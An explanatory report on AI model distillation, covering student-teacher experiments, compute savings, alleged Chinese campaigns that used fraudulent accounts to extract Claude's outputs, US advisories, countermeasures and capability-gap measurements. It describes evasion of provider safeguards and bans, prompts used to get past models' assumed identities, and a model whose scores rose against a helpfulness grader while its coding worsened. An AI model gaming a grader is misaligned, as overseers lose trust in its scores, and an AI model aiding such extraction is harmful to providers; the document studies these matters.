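| 32 billion, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student with 32 billion parameters is about a twentieth the size of its teacher but kept most of the teacher's ability. Smaller students lost more in some subjects than in others. The smallest still solved 84 percent of the MATH-500 problems, but on GPQA it scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. GPQA questions require more knowledge, and a small model has less room to store it.

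The last row comes closest to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no text from R1. The distilled model beat this one on every benchmark, by 26 points on AIME and 7 on GPQA. Distillation also took far less compute. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so three passes through 4.3 billion tokens would take about 1,700 hours on one H800 chip at 40 percent of its top speed, or about a day on 70 chips. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base for R1, took more than 2.6 million chip-hours.

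DeepSeek's paper describes training these students by ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from R1, which is what an API can supply. Epoch AI writes that the students learned from R1's full probabilities, so its description understates how relevant the experiment is to outside distillation. DeepSeek did have advantages over an outsider, since it could read all of R1's reasoning and take as many samples as it liked.

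Different testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports a GPQA score of 33.2 percent for the 7-billion-parameter student, while DeepSeek reported 49.1 percent. On AIME 2024 the two results differed by only 4 points. It is therefore safer to compare models within one team's table than across tables.

### What makes good training data

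Most companies keep their recipes for training data secret. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to develop a good public one. In each, they generated 31,600 examples using one method, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on them and tested it on eight benchmarks.

The choice of questions mattered most. For programming questions, the average score ranged from 21.6 to 38.8 percent depending on their source. Questions from the two best sources worked better than a mixture from sixteen. Asking the teacher the same question up to 16 times was a good way to get more data. Surprisingly, throwing out answers that looked wrong did not help.

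The weaker model was sometimes the better teacher. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 in every subject, although R1 scored 8 points higher on GPQA and 23 points higher on another science test. The team used QwQ-32B and 1.2 million examples to train a 7-billion-parameter student that beat DeepSeek's student of the same size by an average of 12.4 points on 12 benchmarks. Both students started from versions of Qwen2.5, so most of the difference probably came from the data.

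*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as teachers for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but was the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9 percent on three benchmarks, while the student of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker Chinese model, averaged 18.2 percent. This may be because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning, while the other four teachers are open-weight models that show theirs. The Chinese models' way of working may also have been easier to imitate.

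If this holds generally, a follower gains less from access to the best model than one might expect. Lambert draws that conclusion and adds that open-weight models may be easier to distil. But the students here had only 8 billion parameters, and a much larger student might learn more from a stronger teacher.

More queries do not always help. When Raoof and colleagues increased their data from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by running the teacher repeatedly on the same tasks, the scores hardly changed. Scores improved again when the team rewrote some of the tasks to vary them. Their final set of 100,000 examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. A follower that distils a model for agent work therefore needs many varied tasks, which the teacher's API provides only if the follower asks for them.

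### How much compute distillation saves

Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with its size, data and training compute. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple published one for distillation in 2025. They found that if a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does as well or better. If someone has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary training is usually better.

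A follower is in the favourable position because the leader has already trained the teacher. But the scaling law implies that distillation mostly saves compute and does not raise the limit of what the student could have learned without a teacher, given enough compute. Apple's experiments used the teacher's probabilities during pre-training, so the exact numbers do not apply to fine-tuning on text from an API.

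In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distillation could cut the compute needed for broad, near-frontier ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The estimate was for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute.

Epoch compared the scores of models distilled from R1 with what ordinary models achieve for a given amount of pre-training. To reach the same score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Such a large difference between the two benchmarks suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability.

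Olmo 3 is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic examples with long reasoning, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. Epoch says that it outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that it was the best thinking model of its size among those whose data and code are also public. Since distillation was only one part of the training method, Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's effect. The token count also excludes the computing needed to generate synthetic data, which took the Olmo team millions of chip-hours, according to Interconnects.

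OpenAI has not published the sizes of its mini models, but judging by their speed, Epoch thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the gap is much larger on some benchmarks.

According to Epoch, these figures only "weakly suggest" a several-fold saving. One is in tokens and another in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Developers also tend to tune distilled models for particular benchmarks, which makes the saving look larger than it is. The estimate seems reasonable as a rough guide, but it is consistent with both a three-fold and an eight-fold saving, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company with a tenth of the leader's compute.

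An outside distiller uses the leader's chips to generate its training data and pays for the data at API prices. Lambert describes this as a shortcut to more compute, which is especially useful to a Chinese company that has money but cannot buy enough chips.

### Distilled data or reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text used to produce most of a model's improvement in post-training. Lambert argues that this changed as developers scaled up reinforcement learning. In his account, distilled text now mostly gives a model its first reasoning habits, and the remaining improvement comes from a long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The teacher cannot replace the reinforcement learning, which has to reward the student's own attempts. Producing those attempts uses most of the compute, and the follower has to supply it.

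DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this view. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, without any worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, almost as high as R1's 79.8. R1-Zero was weaker at programming, scoring 50.0 percent on LiveCodeBench against R1's 65.9, and its reasoning was hard to read because it mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed much of this with later training stages.

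Weaker models need the start much more. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion model on agent tasks in several ways:

| Training | Average score on three benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.6 |
| Distilled examples alone | 15.1 |
| Distilled examples, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning added less than 1 point to the original model but more than 6 to the distilled one, because this kind of training works by comparing successes with failures. DeepSeek's method has the model attempt each question 16 times and compares each attempt with the group's average. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16. If distillation raises its success rate to 5 percent, that share rises to 56 percent.

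After a model has trained on some distilled examples, reinforcement learning can replace many of the rest. On seven benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 distilled examples and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks averaged 27.9 percent, compared with 27.4 percent for a model trained on 100,000 distilled examples alone.

A follower can also get its start without a foreign teacher. It can have its own model attempt each problem many times and fine-tune the model on the successful attempts, or pay experts to write out solutions. Both take longer or cost more than buying answers, but Chinese companies have strong base models and plenty of experts to hire. For them, Lambert's claim is probably right in most fields. Distilled data should be most valuable in a new field where their models almost always fail. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American companies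 are far ahead.

### Teachers as cleaners and graders

CNAS objects that a teacher can do more than write examples. It can also remove errors and duplicates from training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but when a large piece of software is converted to another programming language, only a very capable model can judge whether every feature still works. If followers use the leader's models this way, more reinforcement learning does not necessarily make them less dependent on the leader.

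The case for cleaning has some experimental support. Guha and colleagues asked small OpenAI models to pick out difficult questions, or questions that needed long answers. In mathematics and programming, this raised average scores by 4 to 6 points more than choosing questions at random. But the models that did the sorting were cheap, so the method does not require access to a frontier model. Sorting the answers instead of the questions did not help.

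Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest models as graders, because grading by a model works poorly and would cost too much. R1-Zero's training supports his point about cost, since it took 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. Sending all of these to a competitor's API would be expensive and hard to hide.

A follower could use a few hundred thousand queries to a stronger model to build its own grader, which it could then run as often as it liked. DeepSeek built a similar grader to teach R1 to be helpful, using 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared four times each. According to the same paper, when DeepSeek trained too long against its helpfulness grader, the model's scores rose while its programming got worse, so the company used graders of this kind only for the last 400 steps of R1's final training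 stage. A better grader should be harder to fool, but it is unknown how much better a grader built with a frontier model would be than one a Chinese company could build by itself.

CNAS explains that outsiders cannot directly measure how much distillation helps, because they would have to train a Chinese company's model with and without the distilled data, and they have neither the base model nor the data. At full scale, the test would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The public experiments are much smaller, and most of them distill a large model into a much smaller student. A national project would want a student as large as the teacher, and the trend among R1's students suggests that such a student would lose less of the teacher's ability.

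### When a student can pass its teacher

R1's own training included a case of distillation in which the student was the same size as the teacher. The partly trained version of R1 that wrote the 600,000 solutions solved 30.4 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original V3 base model on those solutions and the 200,000 other examples. The new model solved 33.2 percent of the hard problems and did about as well as its teacher on the easier ones. The 3-point difference could be chance, but the student performed at least roughly as well as the teacher.

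A student can go further in several ways. It can learn only from the teacher's best work. R1 solves AIME problems on 79.8 percent of its attempts, but with 64 attempts at each problem, it solves 90 percent of them at least once. A student trained only on the correct solutions therefore learns from better work than the teacher's average. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, as Motif 3 did with its seven specialists, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation ends.

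Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus. Sonnet passed the released Opus, but may not have passed the version it was distilled from. An outside rival can distil only the models the leader sells. To get ahead of the leader's best model, it would need its own reinforcement learning and probably a stronger base model. DeepSeek's researchers likewise concluded that going beyond existing levels of intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

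## Reported distillation campaigns

Most of what outsiders know about distillation at full scale comes from the American government and the American companies whose models were distilled. OpenAI made an early accusation in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. According to a later account in Interconnects, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had gotten OpenAI's API to reveal reasoning that OpenAI hid from customers. The White House adviser David Sacks said at the time that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security.

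### What the companies reported

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers without permission.

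DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges. It collected Claude's reasoning, used Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, and gathered replies on political subjects that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot and MiniMax mostly wanted Claude's ability to write code and use tools as an agent. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently expected the newest teacher model to be the most useful, although the strongest teacher in the OpenThoughts-Agent experiments produced the worst student.

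In a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Reuters saw the letter, and AsiaOne carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic wrote that people affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 a day over 45 days and is well over the total for the three earlier campaigns.

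Google and OpenAI have also published reports. According to CNAS, Google described a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to extract chains of thought, but did not explicitly identify who was behind it. OpenAI described a "maturing ecosystem" in China that changed its methods as OpenAI's defences changed.

The table lists Anthropic's figures for each company, with the volume of text they would imply at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

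| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Implied tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | Agentic coding, use of tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

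### How a company arrives at such a count

Anthropic looks for coordinated requests in its own traffic. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic then uses internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata to try to identify who controls the accounts. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and that the metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Finally, Anthropic adds up the exchanges from all the accounts it has attributed to each company.

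The attribution of the accounts matters more than the number of exchanges, because no single account stands out. The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Outsiders can't check the attribution because the logs are private. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank that supports stronger defences, describes every count as a provider's allegation that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for limits on chip sales to China.

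The count could be too high or too low as a measure of distillation. It excludes accounts that Anthropic never detected and everything the same companies took from other providers. But some of the exchanges may have been ordinary work. American officials say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and review its own software, and a log of that work would look much like data collection for a coding model. Some exchanges may also never have been used for training.

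SCSP gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges, but its figures for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. The difference probably comes from rounding. Adding Anthropic's "over 16 million" for three of the companies to the fourth company's 28.8 million gives SCSP's total, but the three companies' individual figures add up to 16.55 million.

### From exchanges to tokens

In February, Nathan Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had taken 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He multiplied their combined 16.4 million exchanges by an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. He considers this enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning used 20 billion tokens, and he thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable.

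DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, containing about 4.3 billion tokens, to distil R1 into smaller models. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.4 billion tokens, while another figure credited to Epoch is about 4 billion. The higher figure looks like an estimate based on an assumed length, since 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each would contain exactly 6.4 billion. The figure of about 4 billion is better supported, and by that figure Moonshot and MiniMax took 35 to 90 times as much text as DeepSeek needed for its smaller models.

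CNAS goes further, writing that the tokens exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude" even when divided among three companies. A third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS uses for R1's dataset. That is about one order of magnitude. Dividing by three also hides how uneven the campaigns were. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to less text than its own R1 dataset, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model.

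These comparisons all depend on the assumed length of an exchange. A coding agent sends the whole history of a task back to the model at each step, so most of the tokens in a long exchange may be repeats or text the customer supplied. If Claude wrote only 1,000 new tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together got about 16 billion, which is still several times R1's dataset. Lambert adds that much synthetic data work turns a large amount of model output into a small amount of good training text. The raw volume is therefore an upper limit on what reached the student model, and in the experiments on agents, more text on the same tasks added little.

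### The advisory of September 2026

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (8 September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government probably knows about it.

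The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence that distillation is "core", because the amount of text a company collects does not show how much of its model's ability came from that text. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took 14.8 trillion tokens, almost 40 times the top of Lambert's range, and the Chinese companies also run their own reinforcement learning. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish. They write that distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but do not say by how many months.

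They also call DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. If they mean the cost of the queries, it would have been small. At $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's list price for its reasoning model o1, a dataset of 6.4 billion tokens would have cost less than $400,000. They more likely mean what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a teacher model, which is more relevant but much harder to estimate.

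Most of the American models that the agencies say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 came out after V3 and R1 did. The agencies name twelve models and date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, too late even for the period the agencies give. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a model listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time.

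The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 late in the year. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to V3.2, but not to R1, whose May update came before either model. The MiniMax entry supports this explanation. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a teacher for M2, although Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, after MiniMax released M2 in October. MiniMax later released several more versions under the M2 name.

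If so, the list is evidence about DeepSeek's later models but gives little evidence about the original R1, which did most to convince people that China was catching up. The list does not include o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek had most reason to copy in late 2024. When the journal Nature reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the public web. R1-Zero's success without worked examples makes their denial more plausible but does not prove it.

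### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The sharpest dispute over a single model concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Within days, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it. The agencies repeated the charge in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Claude Fable 5 data to train K3.

Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded to the accusation in a post reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot deserved a Guinness record for researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days.

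The window was probably longer. According to AsiaOne's June report, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, and Anthropic then disabled access worldwide. So Fable must have been available before 12 June, at least 33 days before K3. Xia's date of 1 July may be when access resumed. If Moonshot was quick enough, it could have collected Fable's answers before the shutdown and used them while the model was offline.

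Even five weeks is very little time for this. Fine-tuning on a few billion tokens takes days, but K3's pre-training must have been finished or nearly finished by June. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably had no impact as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot might still have added some Fable data in a late round of fine-tuning. The agencies' statement would then be literally true, but the Fable data would not explain most of K3's ability.

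K3 is more likely to have been distilled from earlier Claude models. Anthropic had counted 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges by February, and the agencies' list for Moonshot includes four Claude models from 2025. But Moonshot denied using distillation to build K3 and credited its own innovations. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some praised K3's technical advances. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

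A model's output sometimes contains clues to its training. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test in which a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences used prompts to get past several models' assumed identities. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then gave its name as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its developer. Lambert thinks such answers come from training on a teacher's text, but a model could also pick them up from the many chatbot transcripts on the web. Watermarks, statistical patterns that a developer hides in its model's text, can carry over into a student and would be better evidence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government had found American watermarks in many Chinese models. Others could check this claim if the results were published.

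### China's reply

The day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called its allegations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. In July the ministry had already said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported. American companies quite likely have, since anyone may download the weights of many Chinese models and several public training recipes use them as teachers. But distilling a model whose owner has released its weights is different from using false accounts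 to get around a ban.

American officials draw a similar line. Kratsios praised the distillation that companies use to make smaller, more efficient models but objected to large, covert campaigns. The legal position is less clear than either government suggests. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, argues that copyright does not fit because an AI model cannot be an author and distillation does not copy the model's code. It also considers patents a poor fit. A breach of the terms of service is easier to show, but a company would still have to enforce those terms against a rival in another country. Cheung cites a Chinese legal scholar who considers such terms practically unenforceable. The scholar wants Beijing to let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the owners object.

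The two sides were somewhat closer in private. American and Chinese regulators discussed distillation in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Chinese officials defended the technique and made no concrete commitments, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters or the Global Times about Anthropic's accusation.

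### What Chinese documents describe

For the November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The people who did the work wrote much of this evidence, so it does not depend on the American companies' logs. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

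A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation saves money because a developer pays once for an answer to a hard question and can train on it repeatedly. Government documents encourage distillation to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. These projects are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes. They confirm that Chinese developers learn from American models, but do not show how much distillation has contributed to the leading Chinese models.

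Military researchers have published similar work. In a report that MyJoyOnline republished in the summer of 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents with military links, most of them collected by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing wanted a program to summarise sensitive source code but could not send classified material to a foreign company. They had GPT-3.5 summarise other code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely on military networks. At the North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a system that could monitor social media.

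Cheung describes a policing project in which researchers at Xidian University, working with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, trained a model on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team collected eight answers to each question and corrected the weak ones by hand. Most of the public security research he found distils Chinese models instead. One project shrank a face recognition model so that it could run on the processor inside a street camera.

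The American models in these papers are old and mostly weak by current standards. Cheung points out that Chinese military journals publish one to two years after the work, so the researchers can now do at least what the papers describe. Some of his evidence is less relevant than it appears. He presents one paper as an effort to hide distillation, but its title indicates that it is about planting a hidden flaw in federated learning, where several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Several of the drone projects in the Reuters report shrink image-recognition models and may have nothing to do with American AI.

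The armed forces probably gain more from ordinary Chinese models than from their own distillation projects. CNAS reports that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek. The unit therefore has access to whatever DeepSeek has learned from American models. Cheung concludes that distillation plays an important but "not decisive" role in Chinese AI.

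### How important the campaigns were

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave figures.

CNAS argues that the companies are skilled, well-funded and in fierce competition, so distilling on this scale would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not help them. Their behaviour shows that they expect some benefit, but not that the benefit is large, because the price is low. At $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for text from Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet models, 400 billion tokens would cost $6 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on research could sensibly pay that for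 a modest improvement.

A better argument for the importance of distillation is that Chinese companies have few alternatives for some kinds of data. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, reports that China has no equivalent of the American firms that hire engineers and consultants to write training examples. One team tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality too poor. The author therefore expects independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need distillation most, while a laboratory inside a large technology company can use data from its other businesses. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba does not fit this expectation well, because Alibaba has huge numbers of users of its own and yet apparently ran the largest campaign, perhaps because online shopping data do not teach a model to write software.

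Lambert expects distillation to help most with skills that are new to a developer. But he doubts that it is crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training overall, or that anyone could easily express its effect as a change in the time gap. The agencies have not published enough evidence to support their claim that distillation is the core of six companies' strategies.

### Countermeasures

Anthropic says it has built programs that look for signs of distillation in its traffic and for groups of accounts acting together. It has tightened identity checks for the kinds of account that distillers used most, such as education and start-up accounts, and it shares technical details of the campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for honest customers.

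The three agencies recommend similar measures: better detection, shared intelligence, and subtle changes to the answers that suspected distillers receive. Sharing intelligence is difficult because privacy rules and other legal limits restrict what providers can tell one another. Several cloud companies resell the same models, and CNAS notes that Amazon promises customers it won't share their prompts and answers with the model's developer. A campaign that uses several providers may therefore look small to each of them.

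A company that alters answers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who then gets a worse product without knowing it. Altered answers may also harm a student model less than hoped. When Guha and colleagues removed answers that looked wrong from their training data, the students did not improve, so a small share of spoiled answers might not hurt much either. Well-chosen deliberate errors could do more harm than accidental ones, but the agencies say that some distillers already check answers for tampering. Chinese military researchers have the same worry about their own systems. In January, a team at the Army Engineering University proposed ways to mask the information that a model's public answers reveal.

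Nobody has published figures on how well these defences work. Anthropic reports campaigns that it detected, but not what share it stopped or how much useful data the companies had collected by then. The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic described its defences and in six weeks produced more exchanges than the three earlier campaigns combined, though part of that rise could reflect better detection. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to block distillation completely while a company sells access to its best models, and that limits on chip sales would have far more effect. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of Mythos and Fable in June stopped new queries to those models, but it also cut off every paying customer.

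Bessent has threatened sanctions and trade blacklisting over distillation, and the State Department has told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments, according to Collins. As of June, the Commerce Department had held off putting DeepSeek on its trade blacklist to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Toner advised the Senate to prefer measures, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse of their models, that also help against other threats, so that countering distillation does not take resources away from more serious problems.

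If countermeasures permanently ended distillation, Interconnected expects a temporary setback that would hurt the independent companies most and last until Chinese suppliers learned to produce the missing data. Producing it requires little capital or advanced technology, so the delay might be short. Chinese companies would also keep what they had already gained. Many of them release their weights, so once one has learned something from an American model, the others can distil it from that company's model.

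## Measured gaps between leading and following models

If copying speeds up Chinese developers, it should affect how far their models trail the American leaders. Several groups measure this gap, and since 2024 their results have mostly fallen between two and ten months, depending on the tests and counting method.

### From test scores to months

A comparison over several years needs a scale that covers many benchmarks, because models soon score close to 100 percent on any one of them. Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with the method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method gives each model a single level of ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

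1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. On a benchmark with difficulty 150 and slope 0.2, a model at 155 would score 73 percent. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare two models even if nobody has run them on the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

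Because all the scores are on one scale, release dates can be used to measure the gap in months. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, an ECI of 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, five months before Kimi K2.6.

This result is less exact than it looks, because Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The model would have been eight months behind at the bottom of that range and ahead of every model then on sale at the top. The errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, because the scores all come from one fit, so the uncertainty about the gap should be smaller than this range suggests.

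### Looking back and looking forward

The calculation for Kimi K2.6 looks back, to when the leader had the follower's current ability. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current best. If the follower is *d* points behind, the leader gains *a* points a year and the follower gains *b*, then

backward gap = *d*/*a* years, and forward gap = *d*/*b* years.

A follower's lag can be measured back to when the leader had the follower's current score, or forward to when the follower will reach the leader's current score. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trends of 18.1 points a year for Anthropic's public models and 13.8 for Moonshot's. At those rates, a six-point gap is four months measured back and just over five measured forward.

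scaling01 also worked out both gaps for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI of 155.5 lies between those of two OpenAI models from February and March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. For the forward gap, scaling01 took as the target Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April but did not put on general sale, with an estimated ECI of 161. Moonshot's trend would reach 161 in late December, 8.6 months after the announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a whole would take 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14. These forecasts assume that nobody speeds up or slows down.

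### The gaps since 2023

In data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had been American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. SCSP used a chart of Epoch AI's index to put the gap at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, so converting the early gap from points to months at today's pace would understate it.

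For open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, Epoch AI put the average lag behind closed models at three months in October 2025. Its figure for early 2026 was four months, or eight points, which it compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to close that gap. The lag in months is probably shorter because the first closed model to pass an open one often passes it by several points, and the lag doesn't include this extra distance. A follower still has to cover it, and at Moonshot's pace, eight points would take seven months.

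*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest measurement, using the Progress Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind the leading public models on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to it. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 93 days on 3 December. Between releases, the gap grows by one day every day, so an average depends partly on when it is measured.

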